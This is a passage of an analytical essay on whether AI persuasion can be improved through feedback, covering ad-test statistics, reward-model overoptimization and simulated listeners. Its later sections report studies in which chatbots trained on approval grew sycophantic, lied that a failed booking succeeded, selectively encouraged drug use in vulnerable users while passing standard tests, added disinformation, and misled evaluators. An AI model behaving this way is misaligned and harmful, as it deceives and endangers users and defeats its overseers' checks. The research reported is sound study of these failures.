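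Even the larger experiment shows only that the ads had an effect. To find out whether they made money, the retailer has to distinguish $0.35 in extra sales from the break-even point of $0.28. That $0.07 difference is a fifth of the full effect. Detecting it with the same reliability would take 25 times as many people, or 50 million, because the number needed rises with the square of the reduction. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10% return. The median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to detect a 10% return. These results may not apply to small firms or new products, where a profitable campaign raises sales by a larger percentage and is easier to detect.

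An optimizer that chose ads by their sales in tests like these would mostly choose ads that sold well by chance. Kohavi (2026) describes an extreme case, an experiment with 919 visits that found an effect of 55%. Three replications with about two to three million users each found effects of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically distinguishable from zero. More data corrects this kind of error, but not the error that arises when the people who see an ad differ from the people they are compared with.

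### Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't

Experiments require a control group that doesn't see the ads, so the advertiser reaches fewer people and the platform earns less. Many advertisers skip the experiment and compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't. But platforms aim ads at people who are likely to respond, and many of those people would have bought the product anyway.

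A small existing difference between people who see an ad and people who don't can be much larger than the ad's effect. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an ad costs half a cent per viewer and each extra sale brings $30 in profit, so the ad breaks even if it produces one extra sale per 6,000 viewers. If the viewers were already one percentage point more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference would be 60 times the break-even effect. Lewis and Rao assume a difference of ten percentage points, which makes it 600 times.

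In principle, statistical adjustment can remove the difference if the data describes people well enough. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tested this in *Close Enough?* (2022), using 663 randomized experiments on Facebook and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They tried to recover each ad's effect without the control groups, by comparing users who saw the ad with eligible users who didn't. One method, matching, compares users with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, predicts who will see the ad and who will respond, then estimates the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained. The table shows the median increase in each outcome.

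| Type of outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps such as purchases, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times the true median. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, report similar errors in 15 Facebook experiments. In half of them, the estimated effect on purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used. The 2022 paper attributes the errors it found more to the data than to the methods. Facebook runs a separate auction each time it decides whom to show an ad, using information it doesn't keep, so analysts can't reconstruct why one person saw the ad and another did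 not.

An optimizer that relied on such estimates would spend its budget on people who need no persuading. In experiments cited by Lewis and Rao, eBay paused its ads on searches that included its own name, and most of the people who would have clicked on an ad reached the site through the ordinary search results instead. An optimizer rewarded for clicks would have bought more of these ads. Similarly, a persuasion model could credit a message with opinions that its readers already held.

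### Different audiences for different ads

An A/B test on an ad platform can still have this problem, even though the platform divides users between ad A and ad B at random. The random split only determines which ad a user is eligible to see. Within each group, the platform's algorithm then picks the users most likely to respond to that ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call the result divergent delivery and show that it can make the worse ad look better.

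One of their examples is a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against an ad about saving water. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison can go wrong:

| | Beauty ad | Water-saving ad |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate among nature lovers | 10% | 9% |
| Click rate among everyone else | 2% | 1% |
| Nature lovers as a share of viewers | 20% | 80% |
| Overall click rate | 3.6% | 7.4% |

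The beauty ad does better with both kinds of people, but the water-saving ad appears to do twice as well because the platform showed it mostly to nature lovers. The landscaper sees only the bottom row, since platforms don't disclose how they classify users. Giving each ad its own control group would correctly measure its effect on the people who saw it, but the two ads would still have reached different people, so comparing them would still be misleading.

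Braun and Schwartz saw divergent delivery in 2018, when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, but 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. They could detect this because Facebook reports viewers' gender, but the algorithm also uses many characteristics that Facebook doesn't report.

The problem is widespread. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, using internal data that outside researchers don't have. They counted a difference between the two audiences in a user characteristic as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences were that large, versus only 0.16% in 3,204 tests that compared users eligible to see an ad with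 a control group.

Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and they describe divergent delivery as intentional. They argue that an advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Facebook wants to know how the ad and its targeting will perform together. That is a good argument for this advertiser, but it fails for anyone who wants to apply the results elsewhere. A reward model trained on these tests would reward wording for clicks that were due to the audience, and a writing model trained against it would imitate ads that happened to reach people who click readily. The advantage could disappear in an email or a chatbot, where no algorithm picks the same audience.

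Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance between the two ads' audiences when the ads had identical goals, targeting, budgets, bids and placements. But only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions, and a search of two years of records turned up 17 more. Braun and Schwartz object that audiences can match on visible characteristics and still differ in other ways. Burtch and colleagues partly answer this by also checking the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user.

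### The size of a fair test

Survey experiments avoid both problems because the researchers decide at random who gets which message. What remains is noise, and a standard formula gives the number of people needed to overcome it:

n per group = 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The formula gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It comes from three steps:

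1. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ × √(2 ÷ n).
2. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to clear that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total.
3. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ × √(2 ÷ n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.80² × σ² ÷ δ², and 2 × 2.80² is 15.7.

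A test needs fewer people if researchers also ask for their opinions beforehand, because researchers can then subtract the part of each later answer that the earlier one predicts. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 36% of the original.

The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point opinion scale. The examples come from the Levers experiments.

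| Difference to detect | Example of about that size | People per group | With a prior opinion (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10pp | A leading chatbot against no persuasive conversation | 98 | 35 |
| 3pp | The reward model's gain for the small Llama model | 1,090 | 390 |
| 1pp | The reward model's gain for the newer GPT-4o | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.3pp | One more factual claim in a conversation | 109,000 | 39,000 |

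Researchers can therefore easily show that a chatbot persuades people, but have difficulty showing which of two good chatbots is more persuasive. Optimizing a chatbot requires such comparisons, which get harder as the chatbot improves because the differences left to find get smaller.

Opinions are still much easier to learn from than sales. By the same formula, the retailer in Lewis and Rao's example would need about 720,000 people per group to detect that its ads had any effect, 73 times as many as it takes to detect a one-point change in opinion. Measuring people beforehand also helps less with sales. Adjusting for customers' past purchases removed at most 40% of the variance in Lewis and Rao's experiments, while adjusting for a prior opinion removes 64% if it has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one.

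These numbers would seem to rule out training a chatbot on changes of opinion if a developer had to establish the effect of each reply separately. A chatbot rarely gives exactly the same reply twice, so no reply will reach 3,500 people. The sceptics who say that nobody can measure persuasion at scale would then be right.

### Pooling the evidence

Replies share features, such as citing a statistic or answering the person's last objection. A model can learn how much each feature matters from every conversation in which it appears, so a developer doesn't have to test each reply separately.

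A simple illustration shows how far this can go. Suppose the true quality of replies has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in each person's answer has one of 25 points. Suppose also that quality is the sum of p unrelated features that all matter equally. Each feature then accounts for 4 ÷ p of the variance in quality, and n conversations measure its contribution with an error variance of 625 ÷ n. The share of the variation in quality that a model can learn is the real variance divided by the real variance plus the error:

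learnable share ≈ 4 ÷ (4 + 625p ÷ n)

*Overcoming the winner's curse* uses the same kind of ratio to decide how much weight a company should give to an A/B test of a new product feature. The table shows the formula's results when n is 56,283, the number of conversations used to train the reward model in the Levers experiments. The last column is the gain when the model chooses the best of 12 replies. With perfect knowledge, that gain would be 3.3pp.

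| Features that matter | Learnable share | Gain from choosing the best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 3.2pp |
| 100 | 78% | 2.9pp |
| 1,000 | 26% | 1.7pp |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0.6pp |

In separate tests, the same 56,283 conversations would be enough to compare about eight pairs of messages that differ by 1pp, even with a prior opinion from each person. Pooling the conversations could teach a model most of what there is to know about 100 features. With 1,000 features, the learnable share falls to 26%, but the model still gets about half of the possible gain, because the gain depends on the correlation between predicted and true quality, which is the square root of that share. Adjusting for prior opinions would cut the noise from 25 points to 15 and raise the share to 50%.

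Nobody knows how many features matter in real persuasion. The illustration also makes the task easier by assuming that the developer knows which features to look at, that their effects add up, and that they work the same way on every issue. If a statistic helps on taxes but backfires on immigration, the model has to learn two effects instead of one. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people argue, so it may need far fewer examples than a model trained from scratch.

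Lewis and Rao were doubtful about pooling. They thought that a firm which ran repeated $500,000 experiments might learn what its advertising achieves on average, but that each result would be too noisy to say much about an individual campaign. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, have since shown that pooling can do more than that if a platform has enough experiments. They trained a model on 2,226 of Meta's ad experiments and used it to predict the effects of campaigns it had not seen. The share of the variation it could predict rose steadily with the number of experiments:

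| Experiments used for training | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37% |
| 400 | 72% |
| 1,600 | 81% |
| All available | 88% |

The usual industry method, which credits a sale to the last ad the customer clicked on, predicted 19% of the variation. The model was less accurate for unfamiliar cases, predicting 72% of the variation for advertisers missing from its training data. The share it predicted fell by 25 percentage points when it had to predict results for travel companies after all of them were left out of training, and by 21 points when it predicted across years. So lessons from pooled data can go out of date, as those from the 2018 political ads apparently did.

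This is encouraging evidence for pooling, but the task was easier than judging a message from its text. The model was given click rates and purchases from the campaign itself, so it could estimate what a finished campaign had achieved but could not rate an ad nobody had seen. Pooling also removes only noise. If the platform keeps showing one style of ad to keener customers, the model will overrate that style, and adding more tests will make it more confident in the error.

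### What the reactions cost

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and paid them a fixed fee. In the study of 617 political ads, the simulated Senate campaign had a survey budget of only $2.50 per respondent. A nine-minute conversation takes longer than watching an ad, so the table also shows the cost at an assumed $5 per person. The table excludes staff and computing costs.

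| What the developer wants | Conversations | At $2.50 each | At $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| To compare two messages that differ by 1pp | 7,100 | $18,000 | $35,000 |
| Data for a reward model like the one in the Levers experiments | 56,283 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| Ten rounds of the same amount of data | 563,000 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| To test 1,000 messages separately, with 3,500 people each | 3.5 million | $8.8 million | $18 million |

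The cost of the reward model's data may be closer to the lower figure. The data came from an experiment with 29,560 participants, so many of them must have held more than one conversation, and the developer has to recruit and screen each person only once.

The expense of practising on people therefore seems unlikely to keep AI socially weak, at least if its developers are well funded. A few hundred thousand dollars is a lot for a small campaign but little for a government, a national party or an AI company. Even ten rounds, enough for a closed loop, would cost less than many of these organisations spend on advertising. But the estimate covers only short conversations with paid volunteers. Teaching a model to persuade people over weeks, or on decisions that matter to them, would cost much more per example.

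Platforms get reactions without paying participants. The A/B tests that Burtch and colleagues examined all began within a 12-week period in 2025 and contain about 27 billion observations, each recording one user in one test. That is about 480,000 times the number of conversations behind the reward model. Purchases are a much noisier signal than opinions, but platforms have so many more observations that a factor of 73 matters little.

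Most of these records show what people did, not what they believe, but Meta can measure beliefs too. Advertisers can run experiments in which Meta surveys users on its own platforms about their view of a brand. A chatbot company could similarly ask a small share of its users for their opinion on a subject before and after they discuss it with the chatbot. Meta gives up some revenue when it withholds an ad from a control group, and users may tire of surveys, but each answer would probably still cost far less than one from a panel.

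Lewis and Rao foresaw that experiments would favour the largest platforms. Only the largest can put tens of millions of people in each experimental group, and they can use what they learn from big advertisers to advise small ones. Lewis and Rao suggest that a smaller publisher such as the *New York Times* might do better to hand over its advertising to a larger network. The same applies to persuasion models, because a large platform can look for differences between messages that are too small for anyone else to detect.

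### Lasting effects

All these estimates are for opinions measured right after a message. Advertisers and campaigns usually want the change to last until people buy or vote, and measuring a lasting change takes many more people because effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

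If 40% of a 1pp difference remains after a month, detecting the remaining 0.4pp takes 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25 times as many people, or about 22,000 per group instead of 3,500. If a third of the participants don't return for the second survey, the researchers have to start with 33,000 per group and pay most of them twice. The true number is probably higher, because an opinion from a month ago predicts today's answer less well than one from ten minutes ago. The comparison is also biased if the people who drop out of one group differ from those who drop out of the other.

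Measuring sales for longer doesn't always make an ad's effect clearer, because each extra week adds as much noise as the one before but less of the effect. Lewis and Rao show that including another week helps only if the ad's effect that week is more than half the average of the earlier weeks. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the average is 3.5%, so the third week is worth including only if the ad raises sales by more than 1.75% that week. Advertisers who follow this rule will often stop measuring while the ad still has some effect.

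Waiting to measure people's opinions also slows training. A developer who rewards immediate changes of opinion could in principle complete a round of training every few days, while one who waits a month for each set of answers can complete at most twelve a year. But the faster developer can't tell whether a reply changes someone's mind for good or only for a few days, so the training will reward both kinds of reply equally.

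## Can ratings, engagement or simulated people replace measured belief change?

Developers can get feedback without waiting a month for survey answers. They can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users for free and check usage logs to see whether those users return. They can also have an AI simulate a listener and report whether the listener's view changed, in seconds and as often as they like. Each of these measures is a proxy for belief change, as clicks were for purchases at Meta. A proxy that tracks belief change in a developer's initial data can stop tracking it once a model has been trained to raise the proxy.

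### How a proxy comes apart from its target

Suppose a chatbot argues for cheaper bus fares and begins each reply by agreeing with something the person said. A little agreement makes people more willing to listen, but every extra sentence of it leaves less room for argument. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Sentences of agreement | Average rating out of 100 | Persuasive effect |
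|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8pp |
| 1 | 65 | 9.5pp |
| 2 | 70 | 10pp |
| 4 | 80 | 8pp |
| 6 | 90 | 2pp |

In the developer's logs, each reply contains zero to two of these sentences. Within that range, better-rated replies are also more persuasive, so ratings look like an excellent proxy for persuasion. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its ratings, which climb from 65 to 90 while the persuasive effect falls from 9.5 to 2 percentage points. The ratings are accurate, so collecting a million more would not reveal the problem, which is that ratings stop tracking persuasion once replies contain more than two of these sentences.

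In a noisy ad test, luck inflates the winner's score, but this only reduces the gain from picking the highest score. In the bus-fare example, however, picking the highest score eventually does harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Using people would have taken too many judgments, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of replies, then used the smaller models to improve a chatbot. As they optimized harder, the small models' scores kept rising. The stand-in's score rose too, levelled off and then fell. When a small model picked the best of many drafts, the stand-in's score followed this curve:

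true improvement ≈ d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from the original ones. α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β describes how quickly that usefulness declines. The true improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit when they went up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true score.

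Gao and colleagues also calculated what a closed loop would add, though they didn't run one. For reinforcement learning, their curve is d × (α − β × log d). Suppose the developer stops at k equally spaced points to collect fresh judgments and train a new reward model. Each stage then covers a distance of only d ÷ k, and adding up the stages gives:

true improvement ≈ d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

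Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes α and β stay the same at every stage, and it must fail when stages become very short.

Collecting new human judgments helps only if they measure belief change. In the bus-fare example, ratings would keep favouring more agreement however often the developer collected them, while new measurements of opinion would reveal the problem soon after the chatbot went past two sentences of agreement.

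Preference optimization, the method Alibaba used for its product titles, has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge the results, reports that the same kind of curve describes this type of training.

The amount of feedback also limits how hard a developer can safely optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model the largest achievable gain is roughly:

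σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(p × M))

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible replies, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of replies that are relevant to any one question. Optimizing beyond ln(p × M) risks making the replies worse. The researchers tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a reward model in place of people. The best gain grew almost exactly with the square root of the logarithm of M, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

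By this rule, collecting ten times the 56,283 conversations in the Levers experiments would raise the achievable gain by about 10%, or somewhat more if what the model learns on one issue transfers poorly to others. Feedback would then have diminishing returns, as scale does. But the rule describes a single batch of feedback on a fixed model's replies. Aouad and colleagues leave repeated feedback collection and tests with human preferences to future work.

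### Training against simulated listeners

A simulated listener is also a proxy, since a persuader can learn what moves the simulation instead of what moves people. Language models can predict some human reactions well. In a 2024 study cited in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects from 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. But training a persuader requires a listener that can tell a good argument from a slightly better one on the same subject, which is harder. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that when Anthropic researchers had models score arguments for persuasiveness in 2024, the scores did not match people's judgments well.

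In that paper, Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another Llama model with 8 billion. The listener rated its support for a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the training rewarded the persuader for raising that rating. Training increased the average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points. That is close to the 0.44 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training, but far below the 0.62 of GPT-4o and the 1.27 of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

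The trained model also did better with simulated listeners it wasn't trained on. Training raised its gain from 1.34 to 1.67 with a Mistral listener and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen listener, so it had learned more than how to exploit one listener. But before training, the small model moved the Mistral listener six times as far as the Llama one, and further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama one. Listeners that differ this much can't all be good models of the same people. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the listener's reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable, not to test whether the model could change their minds.

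A simulated listener offers something that people can't easily provide, which is a reading of its beliefs after every reply. The Levers reward model had only one final opinion score per conversation to learn from. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, avoid this with a procedure they repeat at each turn:

1. The persuader writes a message and the listener answers.
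2. The researchers copy the conversation and ask the listener three yes-or-no questions in the copy, such as whether it has become more open to the proposal.
3. They read off the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", then delete the copy so that the questions don't influence the conversation.
4. The change in these probabilities since the previous turn becomes a reward for the latest message.

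The persuader also earns a reward at the end, which depends mainly on whether the listener agrees. After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios on subjects such as healthcare and financial advice. The same model reached 35.8% when its rewards came only at the end, and the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. The trained persuader usually asked about the listener's concerns first, then moved on to concrete plans and asked for a commitment.

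The belief questions were a fallible proxy for agreement. When Liu and colleagues doubled the questions' weight in the reward, the listener's answers stayed just as favourable, but full agreement fell to 30.0%. With no final reward, it fell to 19.2%. The persuader had learned to make the listener receptive without getting it to decide, which the researchers could see because they also recorded the decision. Every listener was an AI, and agreement ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which one they used.

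### Do simulated listeners behave like people?

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated listeners with real ones in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They analysed 255 sessions in which people talked to GPT-5, and in most of them they asked for the person's opinion after every message. About half of the people whose opinions they traced barely changed their minds. The others changed their opinions a lot early on, then went part of the way back.

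The researchers then had another AI read samples of these conversations alongside simulated ones and score how human the listener's behaviour looked. Real people scored 80.0 out of 100. Two simulated listeners, which were ordinary language models given instructions, scored 64.7 and 64.2. A third, which kept an explicit network of related beliefs and updated it by a fixed rule after each argument, scored 81.3. One such belief was that short videos harm attention, and another was that social media make people stupid.

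The third listener's score of 81.3 is one AI's rating of how human a conversation looks, so it doesn't mean that the listener is a faithful copy of a person. In a separate test, the researchers checked how closely each of the three simulators reproduced the final beliefs of particular people. Their average errors were nearly identical, at 0.143 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting from another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151.

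The simulators differed much more in how they reacted to a bad persuader that only repeated one sentence stating that the claim was true or false. This persuader moved both ordinary simulators further than GPT-5's arguments did, by about 8 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. In a ranking with five frontier models, it came second with one ordinary simulator, first with the other, and last with the belief network.

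Training against an ordinary simulator could therefore teach a model to repeat itself, and the developer would see the model's scores improve. Moore and colleagues used only GPT-5 to persuade people, so nobody knows exactly how humans would have reacted to the repeated sentence, but it is hard to believe it would have persuaded them more than GPT-5 did. The researchers did not train a persuader.

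### Competing for an audience

El and Zou trained models on feedback from simulated people, then tested one of the models on real people. The Qwen and Llama models, with 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, GPT-4o-mini played 20 different audience members who chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winner. In one variant, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

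With this variant, the Llama model's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9% of comparisons by simulated customers. When real people compared product descriptions from the two models, they said the trained model's would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The close match is encouraging for training on simulated people. But the human test covered only one model and one task, leaving out the campaign statements and social media posts. People stated a preference but didn't buy anything, and no one measured their beliefs about the products.

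The training also made most of the models less honest, even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product information did not mention. The share of the Qwen model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, according to GPT-4o. Other changes were smaller, and one went the other way:

| Model and task | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
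|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation for the Qwen posts, which makes the changes sound larger. In two of its three headline examples, it also pairs the gain from one training run with the increase in harm from another. The tendency is still worrying, because El and Zou rewarded winning, not dishonesty, and slightly false texts won slightly more often. They argue that competition makes this worse, because a company that trains its sales pitches this way gains customers from rivals that don't, while the public suffers most of the harm from the false claims.

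### Training on users' approval

OpenAI had a proxy fail with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company soon withdrew the update.

The extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* also mentions changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. In a passage quoted by Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI told users that the changes had weakened its main reward signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". So the ratings contributed to the problem, but OpenAI's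 account doesn't show that they would have caused it alone.

The safeguards failed for a related reason. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because it did well in A/B tests with users. Those tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts thumbs-up. Even a very large A/B test can't catch a problem it doesn't measure.

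*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already studied what might happen if a developer trained much harder on ratings. The study ran a closed loop in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters talked to simulated users, learned from their ratings and then talked to more simulated users.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather.

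In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. An average persuasive effect could also miss such behaviour. If 2% of people move by 30pp and nobody else moves, the average is only 0.6pp.

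Williams and colleagues showed that a model can find users who reward bad behaviour even when they are rare. The experiment can't show how common such users are in reality, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to behave this way. For evidence from real people, they cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human approval led models to mislead their evaluators into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

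### More persuasive, or only more agreeable?

An agreeable model tells people what they want to hear. A persuasive one moves them towards a position that somebody else has chosen. Ratings reward the first ability directly and the second only when it happens to please. The studies differ in whose reactions they used and what they measured:

| Study | Reactions used in training | What it measured in real people |
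|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Real users' ratings, with other rewards | Approval and usage |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Nothing |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences' choices | Stated preference between product descriptions |
| Cheng and You | An AI listener's opinions | Whether the listener seemed reasonable |
| Liu and colleagues | An AI listener's beliefs and decisions | Nothing |
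| Moore and colleagues | None | Belief change after talking to GPT-5 |

None of these projects trained a model on a proxy and then measured whether it changed real people's beliefs more than before. The models trained against AI listeners became more persuasive to AI listeners, including unfamiliar ones. El and Zou's model became a little more appealing to human shoppers. The evidence on GPT-4o is that it became more agreeable.

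An agreeable chatbot can still influence people. A user who suspects their family of plotting against them may become certain after a chatbot validates the suspicion. Their belief has changed considerably, but in a direction they chose. An operator who wants to win support for a policy needs the model to persuade people who disagree, and flattery might make that harder. Williams and colleagues found something closer to ordinary persuasion in a third setting, where simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setting unrealistic because the users always had a good experience after choosing the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly.

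Wen and colleagues' evaluators came to accept false answers, which is the strongest sign that training on approval can produce real persuasion. The result also suggests that such persuasion is more likely on factual questions than on political ones. People who ask a factual question want a correct answer, so a model can earn their approval by convincing them that its answer is correct. On a political question, many people would prefer to hear that they were already right, so a model can earn their approval most easily by not trying to change their opinion.

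A developer could test the difference by assigning each model a position at random, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and comparing how much each one changes the minds of people who start out opposed to that position. A sycophantic model should do badly on this test, even if its users like it.

### Better models as better simulators

Progress in general capability could make simulated people more useful, and scale would then strengthen the feedback route as well as compete with it. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, offer some evidence. They asked language models to play a court hearing evidence from historical London trials and to update their belief in the defendant's guilt by a particular rule. One such rule describes a cautious person who moves only part of the way that the evidence justifies:

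new belief = c × old belief + (1 − c) × the belief that the evidence justifies

If the old belief is 40%, the evidence justifies 80% and c is 0.5, the person ends up at 60%. Large models could follow rules of this kind from written instructions alone, but small models needed special training. The researchers also trained small models to persuade a mixture of such listeners. These models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than ones trained only on perfectly rational listeners, even when the new listener was GPT-5-mini. The gain is modest, and all the listeners were again AIs.

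In the re-ranking formula, the gain in persuasion is proportional to the correlation between the simulator's scores and the drafts' real persuasiveness, so a better simulator would increase persuasion even if the chatbot writing the drafts stayed the same. With 12 drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2pp, a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 would add about 1pp, and one with a correlation of 0.6 would add about 2pp.

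An experiment would count the extra point as a gain from feedback, even though it came from a more capable judge. The Levers experiments can't show this contribution because they varied the size of the model doing the talking but not the size of the judge. Gao and colleagues varied the judge's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and larger judges led to better replies, as scored by the stand-in.

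Making a simulator larger isn't enough to make it match real people. A large model can imitate a cautious or stubborn listener on request, but someone has to measure how many real people are cautious or stubborn, and on which subjects. Moore and colleagues made their most convincing listener by adding a structure of beliefs, not by switching to a bigger model. A simulator built from text may also make the same errors about people as the persuader that trains against it, particularly if both come from the same company.

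Checking a simulator against people costs much less than using people in its place. Based on the earlier estimates of sample size and price, it would cost about $2,000 to $4,000 to test whether training against simulated listeners has made a chatbot 3 percentage points more persuasive to humans. A developer could run this test after every round of training, then use the conversations where the simulator was most wrong to correct it before the next round.

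## Do gains in experiments carry over to elections and everyday use?

Nearly all the changes of opinion described so far happened in experiments where researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside experiments, a persuader has to get people's attention first. This matters for comparing training on live reactions with scaling, because researchers have judged both by how much they change the opinions of people who are already paying attention.

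### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search and voice, much like a commercial assistant. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups for the next eight:

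- One group kept the ordinary assistant.
- Another got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The last group kept the ordinary assistant, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

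| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a 100-point scale | about 1pp | about 12pp |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1pp | 21pp |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The open conversation had about the same effect as those in earlier experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect may be zero, since its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

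### Few openings and brief arguments

The covert assistant had little chance to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of its conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had come across the subject.

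Limited reach explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only the people who met them, the effect on those people was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the average effect and still left it at about a fifth of the open conversation's.

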